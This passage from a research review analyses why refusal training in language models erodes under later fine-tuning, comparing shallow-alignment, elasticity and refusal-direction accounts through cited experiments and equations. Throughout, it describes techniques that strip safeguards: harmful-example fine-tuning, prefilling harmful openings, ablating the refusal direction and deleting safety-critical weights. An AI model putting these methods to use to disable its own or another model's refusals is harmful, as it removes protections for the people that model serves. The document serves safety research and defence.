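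*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting as superficial only what a model can gain from retraining its last linear layer, which turns its internal state into scores for each token. Retraining this layer was enough for safety and for reducing toxic language but left a gap on maths and factual questions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that information can be easily accessible without being readable by a single linear layer, and that retraining this layer produced neither short programs nor high scores in maths. The disagreement matters less for refusal, because refusal counted as superficial even under the stricter definition.

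### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning is a harder case for the hypothesis, because a model that learns from its own attempts might discover something that wasn't in its training data. In the usual method for maths and coding, the model tries each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raised its single-attempt success rate from 1% to 60% could add at most 8 percentage points to that chance.

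In maths, Yue and colleagues tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard GSM8K problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. Distillation, which here means training on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

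Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain how the training method can produce this limit. The popular algorithm GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group, using

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, then every rᵢ equals the mean and every Aᵢ is zero, so the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. Standard reinforcement learning changed average pass@256 by −0.5 points across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Cai and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on a few worked solutions from a teacher, for problems at the edge of their ability, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. The teacher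 supplied information that the models had not found for themselves, so this is no clear counterexample to Yue and colleagues.

Other recent results are mixed. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) again found that models trained with standard GRPO solved fewer problems than their base models at large k. But *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes such losses to overtraining, and reports that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable. Even this may not be a new ability, since a model with a 0.1% success rate would fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools over several steps. On one category of tasks, the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts and reached 4 points at 64, the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. *When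 Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) interprets the crossing curves as a sign of how training redistributes success across problems, not as evidence of an absolute ceiling.

A model might also build new skills out of old ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned functions f and g separately. Reinforcement learning then helped it compute f(g(x)), which its earlier training had not included. In a different setting, *Select and Improve* (2026) found such a gain only when the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had included some combined problems.

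*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features in a model's internal activity that appeared only after reinforcement learning. One responds to the template "The final answer is" and another to the phrase "we can write", so at least some of them seem to track formatting more than new reasoning.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but attributes them to the search, interaction or new information that accompanies it. This seems about right on present evidence. The general hypothesis is too strong if it rules out new abilities, although much of what standard reinforcement learning achieves looks like better use of existing ones.

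None of this counts much against the hypothesis as applied to refusal. A base model can already write "I can't help with that", and some base models refuse many harmful requests before any instruction training. Safety training has to teach a model when to refuse, but pre-training can supply most of the knowledge of what is harmful that this requires.

### From superficial to fragile

Even if refusal is superficial in the sense that a short program can add it, we cannot infer from this what will happen to refusal when somebody later trains the model for another purpose. Task complexity is a minimum over all programs, so a low value means only that at least one short program works. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure refusal or test whether any behaviour survived later training.

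We can apply the same measure to removing refusals. Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack shows that a short program can remove them as well. But they chose those ten examples to produce compliance, while a customer who fine-tunes a model on recipes chose the data for a different reason. The existence of a short program that removes refusals doesn't show that training on recipes would remove them too.

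Program length is also missing from the formula for forgetting, which contains only weight movement and curvature. A short program can move the weights a long way, for example by training repeatedly on the same few examples at a high learning rate, or it can leave them unchanged, as a prompt does. A behaviour can also be fragile without being superficial. McCloskey and Cohen's network had no pre-training to draw on, but it still lost its addition facts.

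The argument that safety training is fragile because it is superficial therefore needs another premise, that training on unrelated data tends to alter the same things safety training altered. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews several findings that might support this premise, including evidence that post-training mostly changes early tokens and that safety may rely on a few internal directions or a small part of the network. If safety training acts mainly on the opening of a reply, almost any new dataset will retrain the same tokens. Elasticity, the proposed tendency of a model to revert towards its pre-trained state, would make this overlap less important, because any further training could then weaken refusals.

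The premise could also be true because the safety loss function curves steeply in directions that new updates tend to follow. That is the forgetting view's explanation, so someone can accept the superficial alignment hypothesis and still believe safety erosion is ordinary forgetting.

Researchers could test whether superficiality itself makes a behaviour fragile by giving a model two behaviours that take equally short programs to add, such as refusing harmful requests and ending every reply with a one-line summary, and an ability that takes a much longer program. They would then train the model on data that exercise none of the three. If superficiality were the cause, the two behaviours should fade at similar rates, and faster than the ability. Ordinary chat data would be unsuitable because they give the model practice in an assistant's style but usually not in refusing.

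## The view that safety training is too thin to last

Researchers have offered two explanations for why safety training might be too thin to survive further training. One is that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and training on almost any new data will change those tokens again. The other, called elasticity, is that there is so little safety data compared with pre-training data that further training returns the model to its pre-trained behaviour.

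### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call alignment shallow if it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. To measure this, they took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. At every position k in an answer, they gave a chat model and its base model the instruction x and the tokens of the answer so far, y₍<k₎. They then computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

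D_KL( π_chat(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<k₎) )

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models continued it much as the base models would have.

Such a small change can make a model look safe because the probability of a whole answer is the probability of starting it multiplied by the probability of finishing it once started. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has started, finishes with probability 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is 0.45. If safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0009. But anything that raises the first probability back to 0.5 also brings the probability of the whole answer back to 0.45.

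Qi and colleagues confirmed this in models with and without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same words cut Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully in 42.1% of cases when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40.

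They think ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers do not normally start a harmful reply and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces harmful openings, so the reward model rarely penalises them. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

### What fine-tuning does to the first tokens

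Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 experiments. Its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also moved furthest from their original values.

The supervised loss normally produces larger corrections when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. Its gradient with respect to that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the token. Safety training makes compliant openings to harmful requests very improbable, so harmful examples produce the strongest corrections in the opening tokens, which safety training changed most. This explanation applies less directly to benign data, because a chat model already opens its replies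 to harmless prompts helpfully. Qi and colleagues suggest only that the early tokens may matter in that case too.

If shallowness causes the fragility, making safety training deeper should reduce it. "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model had to refuse straight away, and half the time it had to refuse after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The training data also included harmless prompts with the original model's answers, to preserve its other behaviour. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a benchmark of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained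 model also lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on benign data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

Shallowness therefore comes from particular training methods and is not inherent in refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with a staged version of DPO. On three models, it suppressed harmful answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO, summed over all token positions. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with standard DPO.

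Another test is to protect the opening during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues changed the loss so that the gradient for the token at position t is multiplied by

w_t = 2σ(β_t Δ_t), where Δ_t = log π_chat(y_t | x, y₍<t₎) − log π_θ(y_t | x, y₍<t₎)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, π_chat is the original chat model and π_θ is the model in training. The two models start out identical, so Δ_t is 0 and w_t is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. As training raises a token's probability above its original value, w_t shrinks, and it shrinks faster when β_t is larger. If the probability has grown tenfold, w_t is about 0.02 when β_t is 2, which nearly stops further learning, but 0.89 when β_t is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

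| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat: ASR after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT: ASR after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9%, 4.6% | 81.6%, 1.9% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 79.5%, 8.1% | 83.6%, 9.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4%, 3.2% | 2.0%, 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4%, 3.2% | 2.8%, 2.4% |
| School maths | 3.3%, 2.0% | 2.9%, 1.7% |

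(ASR before fine-tuning was 1.5% for Llama and 1.8% for Gemma, or 0% for both with the system prompt of the identity-shifting test.)

The constraint did little harm to performance on the new tasks, apart from Llama's maths score, which ended at 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The first two rows are weak evidence about forgetting, since their data teach compliant openings and the constraint stops the model from learning them. The summaries and database queries are more informative because they contain no harmful requests. There the constraint affected only how replies to harmless prompts begin, yet it preserved refusals of harmful ones. This suggests that the openings of the two kinds of reply depend on shared weights.

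The forgetting view can also explain the result. The early tokens produce the largest gradients, at least with harmful data, so restraining those tokens probably reduces how far the weights move. Gemma is a bigger problem for the shallow-alignment account. Its safety training was also shallow by Qi and colleagues' measure, but ordinary fine-tuning on the three benign tasks barely changed its ASR. Shallowness is evidently not enough to cause erosion, though it may make erosion easier.

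### Refusal as a yes-or-no choice

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose a version of the general hypothesis that covers only safety. They suggest that safety training teaches an otherwise unsafe model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, an implicit yes-or-no classification, and that a few components of the network are enough to support this. If the model makes the choice at the start of its reply, we should expect shallow alignment, because the rest of the reply follows from the choice. In a later paper, *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), they blame the superficiality on existing methods' assumption that models will learn this safety-related reasoning task implicitly.

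A model can still register harm later in a reply, even if a single early choice determines whether it refuses. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of replies and examined the model's internal state at that point. The later the marker came, the easier it was to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. The reply's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. So a model's internal state can contain strong evidence that a reply is harmful while the model continues writing it. This evidence suggests that safety training has only a thin effect on the words the model produces, though the model's capacity to recognise harm runs deeper.

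### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute the thinness to the amount of data. In their theoretical argument for elasticity, they treat a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. A lower training loss is therefore equivalent to a shorter code.

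They represent each dataset as a tree in which every path is a possible sequence of tokens, weighted by how often it occurs. A finite model captures the tree only down to a certain depth. When the model compresses several datasets D₁, D₂ and so on together, the weight of each branch is an average over the datasets in proportion to their sizes:

p = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + …) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + …)

Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small new dataset, and let D₁ be k times as large as D₂. Ji and colleagues' theorem is that as D₃ grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data, up to a constant factor. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiff one stretches less, and here a dataset's size plays the part of stiffness:

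|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

where Δ is the change in the model's divergence from each dataset.

Suppose developers pre-train a model on 10 trillion tokens and align it on 1 billion, so k is 10,000. If the new data raises the model's loss on pre-training text by 0.00001 bits per token, which nobody would notice, the formula implies a rise of 0.1 bits per token on the alignment data. Over a 20-token refusal that adds up to 2 bits, which makes the refusal a quarter as probable as before. If this were right, it would explain why models lose refusals while keeping nearly everything else. Under the forgetting view, that pattern has to be the result of sharper curvature.

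### Problems with the theorem

The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, but real models are trained on them one after another. During fine-tuning, the loss covers only the new data, so fitting the pre-training text well does not lower it. The theorem therefore leaves out sequential training, the condition that made McCloskey and Cohen's network forget.

It also cannot account for the size of the effect. If k is again 10,000, adding a new dataset 1% as large as the alignment data to the mixture reduces the alignment data's share by about one part in a million. Yet when Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model on 10,000 safety examples and then on 100 harmless ones, its ASR rose from 0% to 59.6%. In a joint mixture, alignment data that make up one part in 10,000 would already have little influence. A small safety dataset can change a chat model's behaviour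 so much largely because it comes late in training, and the customer's data then gain that advantage by coming later still.

The constant factor also matters, and it depends on a parameter α, which describes how evenly probability is spread over the branches of the tree. The expressions at the end of the proof imply that the alignment data is (k + α²)/(α² − 1) times as sensitive as the pre-training data. For k = 10,000, that is about 3,300 if α is 2 but only about 100 if α is 10, and Ji and colleagues assume that α is large. They acknowledge that the form of this distribution is the main limitation of their theory.

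Even the direction of the effect is unclear. Ji and colleagues define their normalised compression rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so when it rises, the code gets shorter and the fit improves. They prove that it rises for both datasets but interpret the rise as damage. Taken literally, the theorem implies that a little new data improves the fit to both, so the case for elasticity has to rest on experiments.

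### Resistance and rebound

In their first set of experiments, Ji and colleagues tested "resistance", the claim that moving a model away from its pre-trained state is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned base models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B) on one of three datasets, saved a copy after each third of the data, and collected replies from each copy. Then they trained earlier copies on the replies of later ones ("forward alignment") and later copies on the replies of earlier ones ("inverse alignment").

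The training loss was lower in the inverse direction in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, for example, it was 0.2268 when the third copy learned from the second and 0.3229 the other way round. With safety data, the gaps for the two Llama-2 models were only 0.0007 to 0.0142. However, the two directions used different target texts. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable replies, the loss would be lower in the inverse direction even if nothing was pulling the model back.

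The experiments on "rebound" more closely resemble safety erosion. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones, and used a separate model to score the safety of the replies. They repeated the experiment with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews scored better at first, but their scores fell faster once training on the unsafe answers or negative reviews began, and ended up worse. The decline then slowed and levelled off, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the model was close to its pre-trained distribution and had begun to resist further change.

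Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and then more slowly. Versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same trend as pre-training increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues also trained models on negative film reviews first and positive ones second, and again found a rebound. The mechanism, whatever it is, does not seem specific to safety.

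Part of this pattern can be explained without elasticity. A model with more safety training gives unsafe answers a lower probability, so the first unsafe examples produce larger gradients and its safety score falls faster. This does not explain the more surprising finding, that the more heavily trained models ended up with lower scores. But the second dataset always taught the opposite of the first, and Ji and colleagues measured safety and sentiment scores, not how close the model's predictions were to those of the pre-trained model. A low safety score could therefore mean that the model had learned from the unsafe examples or that it had reverted to its pre-trained habits.

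### Does more safety training make the loss worse?

Guo and colleagues ran a similar comparison with harmless data in the second stage. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and added either 256 further safety examples or about 10,000. The larger set consisted of harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. Both versions of each model then had an ASR of 0%, compared with 6.2% for the unmodified Llama and 7.3% for the unmodified Qwen. Full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples had these results:

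| Model and benign data | ASR with no added safety examples | ASR with 256 added | ASR with 10,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

In every row, models with 10,000 added safety examples ended up safer than models with 256, the opposite of what we would expect from rebound. Across both models, three training methods and two amounts of Alpaca data (100 and 5,000 examples), this held in 10 of 12 comparisons. The two exceptions came when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 100 Alpaca examples. With LoRA, ASR was 2.5% with 10,000 safety examples and 0.1% with 256. With ASAM, an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss, the figures were 24.5% and 18.7%.

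Guo and colleagues' result counts against the broad claim that a more thoroughly aligned model rebounds further under any later training, which is the claim that matters for customers with harmless data. It does not strictly contradict Ji and colleagues' experiments, because their second dataset taught unsafe behaviour, whereas Alpaca and Dolly do not. Ji and colleagues also started from base models, so their 1,000 to 10,000 examples were all the safety training the models had, while Guo and colleagues added examples to models that had been through a full post-training process. Guo and colleagues' two sets of safety examples may also have differed in more than size.

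The first two columns of the table support the rebound claim more. In all four rows, adding 256 safety examples left the model less safe after fine-tuning than adding none. A short burst of refusal training may improve the score without making the behaviour durable, and much longer training may be needed to make up for this. This is a guess, since there were only three amounts of safety data and two random seeds.

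The elasticity theorem fits the comparison of 256 with 10,000 better than it fits the rebound experiments. If a dataset's size works like the stiffness of a spring, more safety data should make the model's fit to that data harder to disturb. Rebound is the opposite claim, that models with more safety training lose more of it. Ji and colleagues present the theorem and the rebound experiments as support for the same idea, but the two conflict on this point.

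### A return to the pre-trained model

If models are elastic, further training on almost anything should bring their behaviour closer to that of the base model. Plain forgetting does not predict this, because the new data would determine which way the model moves, and it could end up behaving like neither its chat version nor its base version.

The loss of refusals alone does not show that a model has returned to its base state, since there are many ways to stop refusing. Further training does not move the weights back towards the base model by default either. If safety training moved the weights a distance a from the base model and later fine-tuning moves them a distance b at right angles to that, they end up √(a² + b²) from the base model, which is further than before. They get closer only if the new updates partly reverse the old ones. A model's behaviour could revert even while its weights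 move further away, but whether it does has to be measured.

A direct test would give the base, chat and fine-tuned models the same harmful prompts and compare their predictions. Elasticity predicts that the fine-tuned model will diverge less from the base model than the chat model does. Qi and colleagues measured how far their fine-tuned models had moved from the chat model, which shows the size of the change but not whether it was back toward the base model.

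Base models that already refuse harmful requests provide another test, because a chat model that returned to its base model's behaviour would still refuse them. The Qwen base model in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* refused nearly all harmful requests. Yet in Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 63.6%. The two studies used different prompts and perhaps different versions of Qwen, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if the base version of Qwen2.5-7B also refuses most harmful requests, fine-tuning made the chat model more compliant than it had been either before or after safety training, rather than returning it to its pre-trained behaviour.

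If alignment is shallow, the damage should instead be concentrated at the start of the reply. Fine-tuning on a benign dataset in which every answer begins with "Sure, here is" should then erode refusals more than fine-tuning on the same answers with a neutral opening sentence. Ordinary forgetting could also produce this difference, but there is no particular reason to expect it to.

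## The view that refusal sits in a fragile part of the network

Some researchers attribute the loss of safety training to where and how a model stores refusal. They argue that refusal depends on a few directions inside the network, and that later training disturbs those directions while doing much less harm to the model's other abilities. If so, a model could easily lose its safety training even if that training was extensive and affected much more than the first few tokens of a response.

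### Evidence that refusal is concentrated

This view grew out of two findings from 2024. Arditi and colleagues studied activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer while it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts, did the same for harmless ones and took the difference:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

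This vector r is the refusal direction. To find out whether refusals depended on it, they removed it from every activation x as the model ran:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The product r̂ · x measures how far x points along the refusal direction, and subtracting that amount leaves the rest of x unchanged. According to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, this nearly eliminated refusals of harmful prompts in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and adding the direction induced refusals.

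*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* reports that when Wei and colleagues deleted a particular 3% of a model's weights, its safety collapsed, while deleting a random 3% had a negligible effect.

Later researchers have disputed that refusal lies along a single direction. Some describe a cone spanned by several directions, while others find multiple independent safety directions or a more distributed representation. Others trace safety to a narrow band of middle layers or to about 5% of the neurons. Most of these proposals still place refusal in only a small part of the network.

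However, a behaviour can depend on a small part of the network without being fragile. Arditi, Wei and their colleagues searched for the part responsible for refusal and then removed it. A customer who fine-tunes a model on recipes isn't trying to remove refusal, and if that part is small, the fine-tuning should be unlikely to damage it by accident.

### Why a random update should miss

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* turns this puzzle into a calculation. Suppose a model has n weights and fine-tuning moves them a distance η in a random direction. For a small step, the expected rise in the safety loss is

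(η² / 2) × (sum of the curvatures in all n directions) / n

A random step spreads its squared length evenly over all directions, so its effect depends only on the average curvature. If refusal depends on d of the n directions in weight space, those d receive about d/n of the squared length. For a model with 8 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, that is one part in 80 million, so if fine-tuning acted like a random step, it should do almost no harm to refusal.

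Since fine-tuning does cause harm, real updates cannot be random in this sense. They could reach the sensitive directions in two ways. In the first, the fine-tuning gradient points partly along those directions from the start, so the weights move along them at a roughly steady rate and the damage grows with the square of training time. The paper treats this case as simple and concentrates on the second, in which the gradient starts at right angles to the sensitive directions but fine-tuning reaches them anyway.

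### The Alignment Instability Condition

The theory applies to models and datasets that meet the three requirements of the Alignment Instability Condition. The first, low-rank sensitivity, is that nearly all the curvature of the safety loss lies in a few directions. The second, initial orthogonality, is that the first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in these directions. The third, curvature coupling, is that the gradient turns towards these directions as the weights change.

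A model with only two weights, u and s, shows how this works. Both start at 0. Changing u has no effect on safety, while the safety loss has a curvature of 100 along s. Let the fine-tuning loss be

−u − 0.2us

At the start, this loss slopes downhill along u but is flat along s, so training moves only u. If u grows at a rate of 1, it equals t after time t. But the slope along s is −0.2u, which is no longer zero once u has grown. Training therefore starts to raise s too, at a rate of 0.2t, and by time t it has reached about 0.1t². The safety loss has then risen by

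½ × 100 × (0.1t²)² = 0.5t⁴

This is 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2, so training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. (The calculation ignores a small feedback from s to u.)

The same reasoning works for any number of weights. If training follows the gradient g in very small steps, the change in the weights after a short time t is approximately

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² (∇g) g

where ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Initial orthogonality removes the first term from the sensitive directions, and curvature coupling ensures that the second remains. The model therefore drifts into those directions in proportion to t². Since the damage depends on the square of the drift, it grows with t⁴.

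This quartic law is a lower bound and holds only for part of early training. If the first gradient has even a small component ε in the sensitive directions, that component can outweigh the t² term until about t = 2ε/γ, where γ is the strength of the coupling. Later, terms in t³ and higher can become larger than the t² term.

Curvature coupling also assumes much of what needs explaining. The theorem gives the rate at which the damage grows if the path bends towards the directions on which refusal depends, but it doesn't explain why a dataset of recipes or maths problems would bend the path that way. The paper calls the degradation "structurally inevitable", but this follows only for models and datasets that meet all three requirements.

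### What the experiments test

The paper's main experiments do not test the exponent. They used Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which are smaller than the models in most of this literature. The first experiment estimated the Fisher information matrix from 100 safe answers, one block of the network at a time, and examined its eigenvalues, which give the curvature along the matrix's principal directions. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as low-rank sensitivity requires. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues whatever the behaviour, and the experiment did not compare safety with an unrelated behaviour.

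A second experiment used an overlap score, which estimates how much of the total weight change falls in the high-curvature directions. Because the score is taken at the end of training, it cannot show whether the weights moved in those directions from the first update or drifted into them gradually. Measuring the coupling directly would require second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, which the paper says would take too much computation.

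The exponent itself should be easier to test. Researchers could record the log-probability of a fixed set of refusals after each of the first few dozen updates, and plot its fall against the number of updates on logarithmic scales. The slope should be about 4 under the quartic law and about 2 if the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start. The attack success rate would be a poor substitute for log-probability, because it can jump while the loss rises smoothly. For the same reason, the sudden collapses in safety that the paper cites in support of its law are weak evidence for any particular exponent.

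### The routing account

Guo and colleagues place the weak point near the network's output. In their account, a model learns to represent harmful content in pre-training, and safety training teaches it to route that representation to a refusal. Fine-tuning then disrupts the route but leaves the representation mostly intact.

They first compared the Fisher matrix for safety, computed on 100 harmful prompts with refusals, with one for general knowledge, computed on 100 science questions with correct answers. For each matrix, they measured the largest eigenvalue's share of the sum of the 64 largest. In the baseline model, before they added their own safety training, this share was 0.491 for safety and 0.271 for science. In one of the last layers, the shares were 0.718 and 0.223. By this measure, refusal depends more heavily on a single direction. But an estimate of the number of important directions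 gave 8 for safety and 11 for science, a much smaller difference.

Some of the gap may arise because refusals tend to resemble one another, while the answers to 100 science questions differ. Similar answers produce similar gradients, which concentrate the Fisher matrix in a few directions. A better control would be a harmless behaviour with equally uniform replies, such as referring every question about plumbing to a plumber.

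Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 100 Alpaca examples and measured the curvature again. In the middle layers, the largest eigenvalue for safety kept falling. In the last layer, it grew 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the feed-forward block. In a model trained on the science questions and then fine-tuned in the same way, the corresponding increase was only 1.2-fold.

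They also examined the activations with a logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into token scores as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This suggests that the model kept some of the information behind its refusals, although this information no longer led it to refuse.

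Their last test was activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one model into another. They measured the model's preference for refusing by its refusal margin:

m = (highest score of any refusal token) − (highest score of any compliant token)

They gave both models the same harmful prompts. At the position where the reply begins, they replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations with the safety-trained model's. This closed 96.9% of the gap in margin between the two models. Copying activations in the other direction made the safety-trained model favour compliance.

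Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change, but the test cannot establish this. Only a normalisation step and one matrix multiplication come between the final layer's output and the token scores, so copying all the activations at that point transfers almost all of the other model's decision. This should restore most of the margin wherever the damage occurred. Locating the damage would require replacing only the final layer's weights and running that layer on the fine-tuned model's own activations. The logit lens and the uneven changes in curvature are better evidence for the routing account.

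### Does safety training make refusal sharper or flatter?

The two accounts agree that refusal depends on a few directions, but they are hard to reconcile on how steep those directions are. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, a model finishes safety training with its refusals already in a sharply curved region, and fine-tuning pushes it up the steep sides. Guo and colleagues, however, found that further safety training flattened the region. Training on about 10,000 refusals reduced the largest eigenvalues of the safety Fisher roughly a hundredfold across most layers, and the last layer sharpened only afterwards, during benign fine-tuning.

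This is not a strict contradiction, because curvature can be concentrated in a few directions without being large. The quartic law would still hold in a flatter region, but the damage would start from a lower level. In the paper's analysis, the curvature can also change during fine-tuning, but this should add only constant factors and smaller corrections. An 11-fold rise after 100 examples is still a constant factor, but it would add more damage than tripling the distance the weights move.

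Flattening on this scale could also simply mean that the model has learned its training data well. Guo and colleagues built their Fisher matrix from the gradients of a fixed set of refusals, drawn from the same data they had used for safety training. These gradients shrink as the model assigns the refusals higher probability. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks about tenfold, and the Fisher matrix, which depends on the square of the gradient, shrinks about a hundredfold.

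Likewise, the later sharpening could result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. When fine-tuning makes a refusal less probable, its gradient grows again. This cannot be the whole explanation, since curvature fell in the middle layers while it rose in the last one. But to show that sharpening causes the loss of refusals, researchers would have to measure both after every few updates and find that the sharpening comes first.

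### RefusalGuard and the case against generic forgetting

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, make a more explicit argument against the forgetting view. They represent refusal as a cone, meaning every combination of a few chosen directions in non-negative amounts, and track what happens to it during fine-tuning. In one run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they recorded these values:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After 1,000 steps |
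|---|---|---|
| Alignment of harmful prompts' activations with the original cone | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Drift of the cone from its original position | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Share of the training-driven change that lies in the cone's directions | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ASR | 7% | 41% |

The activations also became less evenly spread over the cone's four directions. The strongest direction accounted for 31% of the total before fine-tuning and 53% after. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that the loss is "not adequately explained as generic catastrophic forgetting alone", because fine-tuning displaces and destabilises the specific structures that produce refusals.

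Their main analysis uses ten harmful examples, and training on compliant answers would very likely change the refusal directions. More importantly, they did not measure a comparable structure for any ability unrelated to safety. The directions a model uses for arithmetic or French grammar might drift just as far when it loses those abilities.

Ordinary forgetting, as in McCloskey and Cohen's network, would also displace internal structure. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri associate catastrophic forgetting with a severe or near-complete collapse of earlier capabilities. By that definition, losing refusals alone would not count, but the disagreement would be partly about what the term means. They report no scores for other abilities before fine-tuning, so we cannot tell how selective the loss was.

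Their training method provides better evidence that the location matters. It leaves the original weights frozen and learns small edits to the activations, with a penalty on the part of each edit that falls in the cone's directions. The training loss is

L = L_task + λ × (squared length of the edits within the refusal directions)

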